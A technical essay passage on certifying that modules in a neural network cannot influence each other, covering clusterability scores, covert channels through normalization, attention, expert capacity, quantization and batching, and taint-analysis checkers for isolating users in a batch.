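Another problem is that rescaling can shift weight magnitude from one layer to another without changing what the network computes. Suppose the first layer of a network computes h_A = ReLU(a) in module A and h_B = ReLU(b) in module B. In the second layer, A outputs h_A + h_B and B outputs h_B. All the weights are 1. The first layer has a clusterability score of 1. The second layer has two within-module weights and one cross-module weight, so its score is 2/3.

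Now multiply the weight from b to h_B by 100 and divide both weights that leave h_B by 100. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so h_B becomes exactly 100 times larger and the smaller weights undo the change. Every output is the same as before, and A depends on b as much as it ever did. The first layer still scores 1. The second layer now scores

(1 + 0.0001) / (1 + 0.0002) ≈ 0.9999

Training on the clusterability term encourages this change, because it raises the score without making predictions worse. Weight decay, a common penalty on all large weights, works against it. The same change is possible in a transformer, where a larger scale factor in a normalization step can make up for smaller weights in the matrix that follows. Filan and colleagues normalized the weights when they trained networks for clusterability, to make sure the result was meaningful. In a ReLU network, a certifier can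 rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have norm 1, and adjust its outgoing weights to match, before computing C. In the example, this brings the second layer's score back to 2/3.

Later layers can also amplify a weak signal that has crossed between modules. If B's signal enters A at a tenth of its strength and a weight in A's next layer multiplies it by ten, that weight counts as within-module and improves the score.

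Finally, the score covers only the layers included in its calculation. In the language models, Golechha and colleagues made the feed-forward matrices modular. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, has its own weight matrices. If these connect all entries of the residual stream, B can reach A through them even when every matrix included in the score has a clusterability of 1.

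The remaining weights in the modular Pythia-70m could let its modules affect each other strongly, or they could be harmless noise. The score is the same in either case, so finding out requires examining the weights or running the network.

### Setting the weights to exactly zero

The squared penalty itself explains why something is left over. Consider one cross-module weight w, and suppose that the prediction error falls at rate g as w grows. Let S be the layer's total squared weight. The term −λC pushes w back towards zero with strength 2λCw/S, which shrinks along with w. The two forces balance at

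w = gS / (2λC)

if we treat S and C as roughly constant. A larger λ makes w smaller but never zero, unless g is zero too. The formula also implies that the surviving weights are the ones that help prediction most, so it would be unwise to assume that they are noise.

In their theoretical argument for modularity, Golechha and colleagues show that a layer made of separate blocks can represent far fewer nearly independent features than an undivided one, which would make the divided layer easier to interpret. Their proof assumes that every weight between modules is exactly zero, and a layer that scores 0.9658 does not meet that condition.

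The obvious remedy is to delete the cross-module weights and retrain the rest. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did something similar with small networks that learned to move around a grid. They gave every unit a position on a plane and trained with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of a weight's size and with the distance between the units it connects. This penalty pushes much harder on small weights than a squared penalty does. They then removed all weights below 1% of the largest in their layer and trained further without the penalty.

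In two tasks that involved avoiding moving obstacles, strong penalties produced fully independent modules, one for each direction of movement, but the networks succeeded somewhat less often than before. In a third task, the agent had to walk to the correct one of two keys. Both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, however strong the penalty was, because neither could choose a direction without it. Some tasks require modules to share an input, and for those the policy should list that input as permitted rather than rely on training to remove it.

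In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They kept fewer weights as the first half of training progressed, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also tested a smooth penalty designed to produce zeros, but it gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity, so choosing a penalty over hard zeros may not improve performance.

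The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with equally good predictions, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes the method as needing much more computation than ordinary training and as hard to extend beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

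Separating a network's modules requires zeros everywhere between them, not just zeros scattered over the network. One of Gao and colleagues' models uses four components to close a quoted string. Those components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit for that task uses only nine, leaving 32 open to other influences. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have an understandable function individually, but also that a single weight can belong to many circuits.

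This should take much less computing time than Gao and colleagues' method. Their method is slow partly because its zeros fall in an irregular pattern, which prevents graphics processors from using their fastest operations, the ones for dense blocks of numbers. Four separate modules are four smaller dense blocks, so graphics processors can use those operations on them.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, give a better idea of how much enforced separation worsens prediction. They trained small language models, with up to about 29 million parameters, on school materials. Each layer was split into six channels, one for each attention head (a part of the attention step with its own weights). When they allowed no weights between channels in the matrices that carry content through attention, the prediction loss rose by 3.3%. When they did the same in the feed-forward blocks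 as well, it rose by about 8%, from 2.42 to 2.62. Since this loss is a logarithm, the 8% rise means the model gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Unlike an ordinary transformer, the baseline already kept the results of attention and feed-forward blocks in separate streams. In another of their experiments, that separation alone raised the loss by about 3%.

It is unknown whether larger models would lose more or less performance. But anyone with a network that scores 0.9658 can test how much the remaining 3.42% matters by setting the cross-module weights to zero and measuring the loss. If the loss hardly changes, there is no reason to keep those weights. If it jumps, the modules were relying on each other, and the developer has to retrain with the weights held at zero, because ordinary training would let them grow back. Anyone can then check the separation by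 counting the non-zero cross-module weights, which is much better evidence than a score that rounds to 1.00.

Even then, the check covers only the divided matrices. Kerce and Fox did not divide the two matrices that determine which earlier words each head attends to, so every head's attention depends on all six channels.

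## Finding the channels that modules share

Two modules can influence each other even if every weight between them is zero, because they usually share other parts of the calculation. For example, both may depend on the same normalization step or the same attention weights. Operating systems have the same problem with programs that share a machine, and computer security researchers have a method for listing the shared parts and checking each one.

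### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking access to files is not enough. The program could store the data until its owner next calls it, or encode a few bits in the customer's bill. If the system prevents one program from writing to a file while another reads it, the customer's copy of the program can signal a 1 by holding a file open, and the owner's program detects the signal when it fails to open the same file. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which another program can detect as a change in speed. Lampson argued that a suitable code can get the data through however small this effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

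Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths that nobody meant to carry information, like the last one. The term now also covers paths through storage, such as the file lock. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored item and the receiver detects the change. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver needs a clock to notice.

Total isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical because even ordinary calls to the operating system can leak. In his alternative, masking, the customer determines what the program puts into each channel, and the operating system enforces this. An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. In neural networks, the counterpart of isolation is to give each module its own copy of a shared resource, and the counterpart of masking is to fix the resource's value in advance so that no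 module can change it.

All of this requires knowing what the channels are, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Ten years later, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* at least made the search systematic. The analyst lists every attribute of every shared resource as a row and every operation as a column. An M in a cell means the operation can modify the attribute, and an R means it can reference (read) it. Only rows with both an M and an R can contain a channel.

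The analyst then adds indirect reads. Suppose logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads that list. Information about passwords may then reach the second operation, so the analyst enters an R for the password file in that operation's column. The analyst repeats this step until it adds no new entries.

Each R gets one of four verdicts. The two parties may be allowed to communicate anyway, the reader may learn nothing useful, or the sender and the reader may be the same process. Otherwise it is a potential channel, and the analyst has to work out how someone could use it. Kemmerer's example is a small file system with eight operations, where two attributes turned out to be potential channels. One was the set of processes that have a file open for reading. A process that may only read the file can signal a 1 by opening it, and a process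 that may only write to the file can detect the signal when its attempt to lock the file fails.

The matrix identifies candidate channels, and the noninterference formula defines which of them are violations. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both methods to the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and compared their strengths and weaknesses.

### A matrix for a transformer

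In the toy transformer without its core, module A handles digits, module B handles letters, and B must not influence A. Suppose the developer has set all the cross-module weights to zero but built everything else as usual. The two modules then share a normalization step and attention weights. The network also has a layer of experts with limited capacity, stores activations as 8-bit numbers, and processes several requests at once.

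| Shared resource | A's operations | B's operations | What B could change for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entries 1–4 | R, M | – | Nothing directly |
| Stream entries 5–8 | – | R, M | Nothing directly |
| Normalization statistic | R, M | R, M | The size of all A's entries |
| Attention weights | R, M | R, M | How much A takes from each position |
| Places in each expert | R, M | R, M | Whether an expert processes a digit |
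| Scale for 8-bit numbers | R, M | R, M | How coarsely A's values are rounded |
| Batch size | R, M | R, M | The last digits of A's sums |

The first two rows no longer look safe once indirect reads are included. A reads the normalization statistic, which depends on entries 5–8, so A's column needs an R for those entries too. The matrix also contains channels from A to B. The toy policy permits influence in that direction, so these channels get the first of Kemmerer's verdicts and need no further work.

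The table omits timing because Kemmerer's criteria for a timing channel require the receiver to have a clock, and a module has none during a forward pass. A person who measures response time does have a clock, so the toy policy had to list response time as an excluded channel.

### The residual stream

In an ordinary transformer, the modules have no stream entries of their own, so the first two rows would have an R and an M in every cell. This path is overt, since the stream exists to pass information between layers. Giving each module its own entries and setting the cross-module weights to zero closes the path but worsens prediction, by an amount that Kerce and Fox measured.

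Kerce and Fox also tried a compromise in which attention heads exchange information only through a table with one number for each pair of heads, or 36 numbers for six heads. With the feed-forward blocks left undivided, this raised the loss by 2.5%, compared with 3.3% when the heads exchanged nothing. An auditor can read 36 numbers, and a zero closes the direct path between that pair of heads, but the table does not give noninterference.

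### Normalization

The most common kind of normalization in current language models, RMSNorm, divides every entry of the stream by the root mean square of all the entries. For a stream with one entry a for module A and one entry b for module B, A's normalized value is

a / √((a² + b²) / 2)

Suppose A holds 1. If B also holds 1, the root mean square is √((1 + 1)/2) = 1, and A's normalized value is 1. If B holds 7, the root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, and A's normalized value is 0.2. B has sent A one bit, although no weight connects them and the clusterability of every layer is 1.

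A single unit in A can recover the bit. If the unit computes ReLU(x − 0.5) from A's normalized value x, it outputs 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. That output can then pass through A like any other activation.

A single entry has less effect in a wider stream. With 1,000 entries that all equal 1, changing one of B's entries to 7 lowers A's normalized values by only 2.3%. But if half the entries are B's and they all double, A's values fall by 37%. In both cases every entry of A changes by the same factor, so each normalization step transmits one number from B to A at each position in the text. That number depends on the overall size of B's activations, not on their pattern or sign.

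LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, adds a second path because it subtracts the mean of all the entries before rescaling them. In the two-entry stream, a becomes a − (a + b)/2, or a/2 − b/2, so B's entry affects A's with a weight of −1/2 before the rescaling. In a stream of n entries, each of B's entries affects each of A's with a weight of −1/n.

The remedy is for each module to compute its own statistic. Kerce and Fox do this for each attention head, subtracting the mean of the head's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Each module then loses information about its overall size. This is serious for a module with a single entry, which would always be 1 or −1 after RMSNorm, but probably not for one with hundreds. Kerce and Fox didn't compare shared with separate normalization, so the effect of this change alone on the loss is unknown. The increases in loss they report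 come from restricting the weights.

### Evidence from self-repair

The two-entry example shows that the channel exists, but not that it matters in trained models. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from research on self-repair. When researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts often compensate for some of the loss, and this is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which would have given the models practice at coping with missing units.

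In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads. They measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded how far the score fell. Self-repair is the direct effect minus that fall. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They tested every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens, and also tested other models. Many heads in the later layers were partly repaired, though the amount varied widely from one token to the next.

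Even some heads in the last layer were repaired. In Pythia models the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer work side by side, so no other part of the network comes after these heads, and only the final normalization could have compensated. If S is the normalization factor before the replacement and S′ the factor after it, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

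Suppose the old score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in the shared factor offsets more than half the loss, and the score falls by only 0.21.

The factor usually changes in this direction because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the whole vector. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, for 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and for all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

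Across models, they estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They warn that this figure is only a rough indication. To compute an average, they had to treat negative shares as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), seems to contradict this. The researchers studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They shifted these neurons' activations towards the values they take on a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than deleting the neurons, and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of the 68 had a negative slope, meaning that they worked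 against the core neurons. On this account, the compensation is already present in the intact model, where some components oppose the verdict, and weakening the core neurons weakens their opposition too.

For the three components that Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely, the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, and in half the cases its effect was in the opposite direction. They do not think this refutes the earlier result, because deleting an activation usually shortens the stream vector, while replacing it with another natural value need not. Both estimates also leave out the normalization steps in earlier layers.

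A certifier should draw a different conclusion from the same data, because even a small share of the compensation can clearly violate noninterference. Most of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues found probably travels through ordinary weights, since they could predict its strength fairly well from how closely the two components' weights line up. Setting the weights between modules to zero would block that part but not the changes in normalization, which are substantial even in this experiment. When the Gemma model processed false statements, changing two neurons altered the final normalization factor by 8% to 10%, which rescaled everything else in the stream.

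The normalization factor must be free to change in any run that tests for separation, because holding it fixed hides any influence that passes through it. Researchers often hold it fixed during an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda suggest this as a way to keep the model closer to its normal state. That makes sense when the goal is to explain what a head does.

### Language models without LayerNorm

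If normalization only helps training, a developer could remove it afterwards. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm step with a constant equal to its average over many tokens. This is masking in Lampson's sense, because no module can influence a constant.

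Replacing every step at once ruins the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned until the model recovered after each replacement. They started with the steps before the feed-forward blocks and ended with the one before the output. An extra penalty discouraged large differences in vector size between positions. The smallest model needed 300 fine-tuning steps and the largest 800.

On web text similar to GPT-2's training data, the loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than in models given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. At worst, the models gave the correct token about 6% less probability on average. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The models also became overconfident, and the largest one failed badly on a few unusual documents. Its median loss on The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, was close to the original's (1.09 against 1.01), but those few documents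 raised its mean loss to 130. Training was also fragile, and some runs failed completely.

Baroni and colleagues also measured how much the final LayerNorm mattered. For each head in GPT-2 Small, they calculated the effect of removing its output from the final stream, once with the normalization factor fixed and once with it free to change. The two results differed by an average of 49% of the effect's size. In the model without LayerNorm, they were identical.

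Some neurons in GPT-2 work mainly through this channel. Confidence neurons have large output weights but shift all the output scores by roughly the same amount, which on its own would barely change the model's predictions. They make the model more or less confident by changing the size of the vector, which the final LayerNorm divides by. When Baroni and colleagues held each of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium at its average activation, one at a time, the loss changed. After they removed LayerNorm, doing the same had no effect. Training therefore produced neurons that use the shared statistic, although nobody intended it as a means of communication.

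Removing LayerNorm in this way doesn't fully separate the modules, because the replacement still subtracts the mean of all the entries. This subtraction is linear, so a developer can merge it into the next weight matrix, where it becomes ordinary cross-module weights that the developer must also remove. For a new model, normalizing each module separately from the start looks better, because training keeps the stability that normalization provides and there is nothing to remove later. Removing LayerNorm is mainly useful for existing networks, and the evidence for it goes no further than GPT-2.

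### Attention weights

To decide how much to take from each earlier position, an attention head computes a score for every position and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A score is the product of two lists of numbers, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one, multiplied entry by entry and then added up. If A and B each supply part of both lists, then

score = (A's query · A's key) + (B's query · B's key)

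Even if the matrices that produce the queries and keys have zeros in every entry connecting the modules, the sum in the query-key dot product still combines the modules. The head then uses the resulting attention weights to move A's content.

Suppose there are two earlier positions, and A's part of the score is 0 for both. A's content is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. If B's part is also 0 for both, each position gets a weight of 0.5, and A receives 0.5. If B raises the second score to 2.2, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9, and A receives 0.1. The second position has no content for A, but the weights add up to one, so raising its weight lowers the weight on the first position.

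This kind of displacement is common in trained models. In one of the original GPT-2 models, Baroni and colleagues found that 55% of the attention heads gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token, leaving less for the other tokens. After they removed LayerNorm, 45% of the heads still did this.

Kerce and Fox left this channel open, reasoning that queries and keys only determine attention weights and carry no content themselves. But a weight that depends on B still gives A information about B. Closing the channel requires separate heads for each module, with queries and keys that read only the entries the policy allows. Kerce and Fox's experiments don't measure how much this would reduce performance. It could well reduce it more than dividing the content does, because a head in A could no longer use B's information to decide where to attend.

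### Experts with limited room

Many large language models contain layers made up of separate small networks called experts. A learned router sends each token to one or a few of them. Experts look like natural modules, since no weights connect them within a layer, but an expert may have room for only a limited number of tokens, so one token can take a place that another would have had.

*Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) gives the usual definition of an expert's capacity, C = γN, where N is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a factor the developer chooses. An expert that receives more than C tokens discards the excess, which might be the latest arrivals, the earliest or a random selection.

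In the toy transformer, an input of eight characters and a layer of four experts give N = 2. With γ = 1, each expert has two places. Suppose the input is 3k0d7a1m and the router sends 3, k and 0 to the first expert. 3 and k take the two places, so the expert never processes 0. If k were replaced with x, and the router sent x to another expert, the first expert would process 0. A letter can therefore change whether the expert processes a digit, even if the expert keeps digits and letters in separate blocks.

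*OpenMoE* (2024) describes the same effect in a real language model. If the router sends line breaks to one expert and a text contains many of them, they soon fill that expert's capacity, and it drops other tokens that arrive later. In some other designs, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that most experts may then take the same tokens, and that in some layers more than 40–50% of the tokens get no expert.

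The competition can also extend to other users' requests, because a server usually processes several requests in one batch. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the experts a token uses can depend on which other sequences are in the batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) treats token dropping as a side channel an attacker can use to learn another user's prompt.

Developers can reserve places in each expert for each module and each request, which leaves some of them empty. They can also remove the limit, so that every expert processes all the tokens it receives. But then the layer has to wait for the busiest expert, and an observer can learn something about the tokens from how long the layer takes. Removing the limit would therefore replace a storage channel with a timing channel. This protects module A, which has no clock, but it does not protect against a user who can measure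 the delay.

### Shared scales and batch-dependent rounding

Kemmerer applied his method to an English description, a formal specification and the program code of the same system. The formal specification contained an attribute that was missing from the English description, and he pointed out that some channels appear only in the code, where resources can run out. Neural networks also have channels that appear only in the code. An analyst working from the network's equations would miss the last two rows of the matrix, because both channels come from the way computers store and add numbers.

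To save memory and time, many systems store activations as 8-bit integers with a scale. Some calculate the scale while the network runs, using the smallest and largest values in the whole table of activations. Suppose all the values lie between 0 and 1. The 256 levels are then 1/255 apart, and A's value of 0.4 is stored exactly, as level 102. If B now produces a value of 255, the levels are 1 apart and A's 0.4 becomes 0. The table can also include other users' requests, and *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports this flaw in more than 200 published models. Separate scales for each module and request close the channel. A scale chosen before deployment also closes it, but cuts off values outside the expected range.

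The channel in the batch row comes from rounding. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and *CoRun* (2026) explains that fast programs choose the split based on the batch size. A request can therefore get slightly different results depending on how many others the server is handling. This is like Lampson's example of a program that slows down the machine, but the observer doesn't need a clock because the load affects the output itself.

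The differences are easy to produce. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a test that used a standard matrix multiplication library to process the same input in batches of up to 64. At 11 of the 12 batch sizes tested, the result was not bit-for-bit the same as when the input was processed alone. Such differences can also change a model's answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, although the model always chose its top-ranked token.

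This channel is narrower than the others because the order of the additions depends on the number of tokens and not on the numbers in them. B can't use it just by changing its activations. B has to change the amount of work, for example by making an answer longer. The toy policy avoids the problem because it releases the length of the sequence and requires the program to process one sequence at a time.

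A service with many users would be too slow if it processed requests one at a time, but it can fix the order of the additions, and doing so now adds much less delay than it used to. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) still described the available methods as a poor fit for real services because of their substantial performance penalty. Xin and colleagues found in November that most of the delay was avoidable. Many fast routines give the same result whatever the batch, and results differ because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. By fixing the few values that determine which routine is used, they got identical results at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic settings of two popular serving programs.

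Their guarantee assumes that, apart from rounding, each request's output depends only on its own input. Experts that drop tokens when the batch is full break that assumption, and so does an 8-bit scale calculated over the whole batch. A developer has to close those channels first. Otherwise, one user's request will still change another's answer, even though the server reproduces the rounding perfectly.

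## Proving separation from the computation graph

To use Kemmerer's matrix, an analyst has to list every shared resource and fill in every cell. A program can do much of this work for a neural network, because a deployed network is a fixed graph of operators such as matrix multiplication, addition and normalization. The program labels the inputs, follows the labels through the graph and reports which ones reach each output. This is called taint analysis, and it is static if the program needs only the graph, without real inputs. If B's label never reaches A's outputs, B cannot affect them.

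Küchler and colleagues built a tool of this kind, the Batch Isolation Checker, to separate users instead of modules. When a server processes several people's requests in one batch, each person's answer should depend only on their own request. The checker can prove this before anyone deploys the model, which also protects against the deliberate backdoors they demonstrate.

### How the checker works

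The checker reads models in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format that stores a model as a graph. It first assigns each user in the batch a number, then labels every input value with its sender's number. It stores these labels in shadow tensors. A tensor is a table of numerical values with any number of dimensions, and its shadow has the same shape but holds labels. The model's weights belong to no user, so they get a neutral label.

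The checker then goes through the graph one operator at a time, using a rule for each operator to label its results. ReLU works on single numbers, so each result keeps its input's label. Addition combines the labels of the two numbers. In a matrix multiplication, each result combines the labels of a whole row of the first matrix and a whole column of the second. Reshaping a table only moves numbers around, so the checker moves their labels the same way.

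Operators that look up entries by position need more care. If the position is a constant, the rule can copy the label from that entry. If the position is random, the rule has to cover every entry the operator might pick, so the checker keeps a separate mark for random values.

Finally, the checker compares the output labels with the expected ones. The model passes if every number in each user's answer carries only that user's label.

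One trace of this kind covers every possible pair of runs. Suppose two runs differ only in user 2's input. At the start, every number without label 2 is the same in both runs. If an operator's result lacks label 2, then all of its inputs lack label 2, so the result is also the same in both runs. Repeating this step for each operator shows that user 2's input cannot affect any output without label 2.

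Separation is much easier to prove for a model graph than for an ordinary program, because model graphs have few branches. *Wanilla* (2025) describes a noninterference analysis for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers can run. For each branch, the analysis has to find the point after which the program no longer depends on which way the branch went. Some tools ignore branches, which makes them faster and reduces false alarms, but they would miss the leak in Sabelfeld and Myers's program, which changes a public variable only if the secret is odd.

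### Two numbers instead of a set

Any combination of users might influence a number, so the obvious approach is to store a full set of labels for each one. With 64 users, that takes 64 bits for every number in the model. Küchler and colleagues store only the smallest and largest label, and combine two such pairs like this:

(lo₁, hi₁) ⋆ (lo₂, hi₂) = (min(lo₁, lo₂), max(hi₁, hi₂))

The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which changes nothing when combined with another pair.

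The smallest and largest user labels are enough because the checker only has to determine whether a number depends on one user or several. The two labels are equal exactly when the number depends on one user. If they are 1 and 3, user 2 may or may not be involved, but the model has failed either way. Once the labels differ, they can't become equal again, because the minimum never rises and the maximum never falls.

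### A trace by hand

Take a batch of two users who each send two numbers. User 1 sends 1 and 2, and user 2 sends 26 and 25. The model has five operators:

1. Multiply each row by a table of weights that turns x and y into x + y and x − y.
2. Apply ReLU.
3. Find the largest number in the whole table.
4. Divide it by 255 to get a scale.
5. Divide the results of step 2 by the scale and round them, so that they fit into 8 bits.

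The last three steps are a simplified version of ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* operator, which also uses the smallest number. Steps 3 and 4 produce a single number for the whole batch. In the table, "1–2" means the smallest label is 1 and the largest is 2.

| Step | User 1's values | User 2's values | User 1's labels | User 2's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 2 | 26, 25 | 1–1 | 2–2 |
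| 1. Multiply by weights | 3, −1 | 51, 1 | 1–1 | 2–2 |
| 2. ReLU | 3, 0 | 51, 1 | 1–1 | 2–2 |
| 3. Largest number | 51 | 51 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 4. Divide by 255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 5. Scale and round | 15, 0 | 255, 5 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Expected labels | | | 1–1 | 2–2 |

The model fails, and the labels show that the mixing began at step 3. The leak is real, because user 2's input can change user 1's result. If user 2 sends 260 and 250 instead, the largest number becomes 510 and the scale becomes 2. User 1's value of 3 is then 1.5 steps, which rounds to 2 and stands for 4, even though user 1's request is the same as before.

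The developer can fix the model by taking the largest number in each row instead of the largest in the whole table. Every label then stays at 1–1 or 2–2, and the model passes.

### The survey of published models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They used all 519 repositories with permissive licences, which contained 1,680 different model files totalling about a terabyte. The checker proved that 361 files had no leaks between users, and it flagged 269. It reached neither verdict on the other 1,050 files (62.5%).

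A file could drop out because it failed a basic validity test or did not use batches. It could also drop out because the tool could not work out the size of every table in advance, or because nobody had written a rule for one of the operators in the graph. The missing verdicts therefore mostly reflect gaps in the tool's coverage and are not evidence that those models leak. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on one cloud server, so computing time was not the obstacle.

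The flagged leaks came from DynamicQuantizeLinear. ONNX defines its scale, which all the requests in a batch share, as

scale = (max(0, largest value) − min(0, smallest value)) / 255

Küchler and colleagues think the leak may be hard to exploit, but it was in 269 files of a popular collection, apparently by accident.

### What a pass leaves open

Each proof applies to one fixed set of input sizes. Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every version that will run in production, since a model could contain a path that works only at some other batch size or length. The checker cannot handle models in which a table's size depends on the data. It does not cover timing channels, and it assumes that the server handles batches correctly and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully.

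The last assumption is strong, because the graph doesn't fix the order of the additions. In the hand trace, user 1's row has only label 1 after the matrix multiplication, but rounding can still make its last digits depend on the batch size. Xin and colleagues list several ways in which the batch affects the choice of routine. For example, a layer of experts may use the number of tokens in the batch to look up its settings in a table.

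As a remedy, *CoRun* proposes that the server pad the work so that the model always receives tables of the same shape, which fits well with a proof for fixed sizes. A fast routine is then acceptable if, at that shape, a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch and whatever the other requests contain. Without padding, the routine would also have to give a request the same result at every batch size.

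Another option is to track labels while the service runs. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for kernels, the individual routines that run on a graphics processor. Each segment of the processor's memory has one owner, either a user or the model. Before a kernel starts, a monitor applies that kernel's rule to the owners of its inputs. If the kernel would mix two users' data, the monitor blocks it.

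Shi and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 29 families of kernels. To check a rule, they translated the kernel into C++ and ran it with symbols in place of numbers, which shows whether the code has any flow that the rule leaves out. If a kernel's code isn't available, users have to infer its rule from sample runs, which may miss a flow. The complete system, which also encrypts each user's data, reduced the number of requests a server could handle by 4% to 10.7%. The system doesn't cover side channels such as timing.

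The monitor also has to control the order in which kernels start. Otherwise, one kernel could read a user's memory while another is overwriting it with someone else's data, and the result would carry the wrong label. This problem arises only when kernels run, not in the graph.

### From users to modules

The same analysis works inside one network if the labels stand for modules. For the output claim, the certifier labels each input feature with its module. For the run-time claim, the certifier treats B's activations in every layer as inputs and gives them B's label. The analysis cannot prove the training claim, because the weights have a neutral label whatever data the developer trained them on.

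The toy transformer needs only the larger of the two stored labels. The core K has label 1, module A has label 2 and module B has label 3. B must not affect A or K under the policy, so the toy transformer passes if no number that belongs to A or K ever has a label above 2.

Most networks fail such a check almost immediately because their parts normally connect to each other, whereas different users' data doesn't need to mix. In the two-input example, the output of f, a + 0.01b, carries B's label, and it would still do so if the weight were a billionth. The modular Pythia-70m therefore fails just as the ordinary one does, despite its clusterability of 0.9658.

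A single nonzero weight from B to A can spread B's label to every unit in A. Suppose A and B each have 16 units in every layer, and only one of the 256 first-layer weights from B to A is nonzero. After the first layer, one unit in A carries B's label. After the second, all 16 do, because that unit connects to every unit in A's next layer.

A shared normalization step spreads the label to every entry at once, so a single one makes the network fail.

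*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that with a shared residual stream, the output of any part can influence any later part. Once A and B have both added to an entry in the stream, that entry carries both labels, and so does everything computed from it.

Training a connected network to suppress interference between modules doesn't make it pass a taint analysis either. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) compares separate expert networks with a fully connected network trained on the same objective. The connected network developed strong inhibitory weights to cancel activity that never arises in separate experts, and some crosstalk remained. In a taint analysis, each of those weights is another path between modules, so the network would fail even if the cancellation were perfect.

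### When paths cancel

Perfect cancellation is the classic cause of a false alarm. The function g(a, b) = a + ReLU(b) − ReLU(b) always returns a, but its output carries B's label because b went into the sum. The nearly identical g′, with one weight of 0.99, gets the same label and does leak b. So failing the check doesn't prove that a network leaks, though passing it does prove noninterference. Settling the question for a trained network that fails requires the values of its weights.

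A more realistic case is a shared normalization step followed directly by a separate one for A. The shared step divides A's entries by a factor s that depends on B. But A's own step then divides by their root mean square, so s cancels:

(a/s) / rms(a/s) = a / rms(a)

The check also rejects this network, but in practice it may be right to do so. Programs usually add a small constant during normalization to avoid dividing by zero, and then s no longer cancels exactly. Likewise, g already failed to cancel in double precision. Terms that cancel on paper often don't cancel exactly in computer arithmetic, so fewer of these rejections are false alarms than the formulas suggest.

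An analysis can reduce false alarms by tracking some values along with the labels, as *Wanilla* does for ordinary programs. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) describes versions with and without values for a closely related task, finding which derivatives of a function are always zero. The "local" version uses the actual numbers. For ReLU(b) with b = −1, it reports no dependence on b, which is correct at that input but not at b = 3. The "global" version reports a dependence, and its answer holds for all inputs, so a certificate needs this version. Both versions can raise false alarms because they overlook cancellations, but for Hill and Dalle a false alarm only slows the later calculation.

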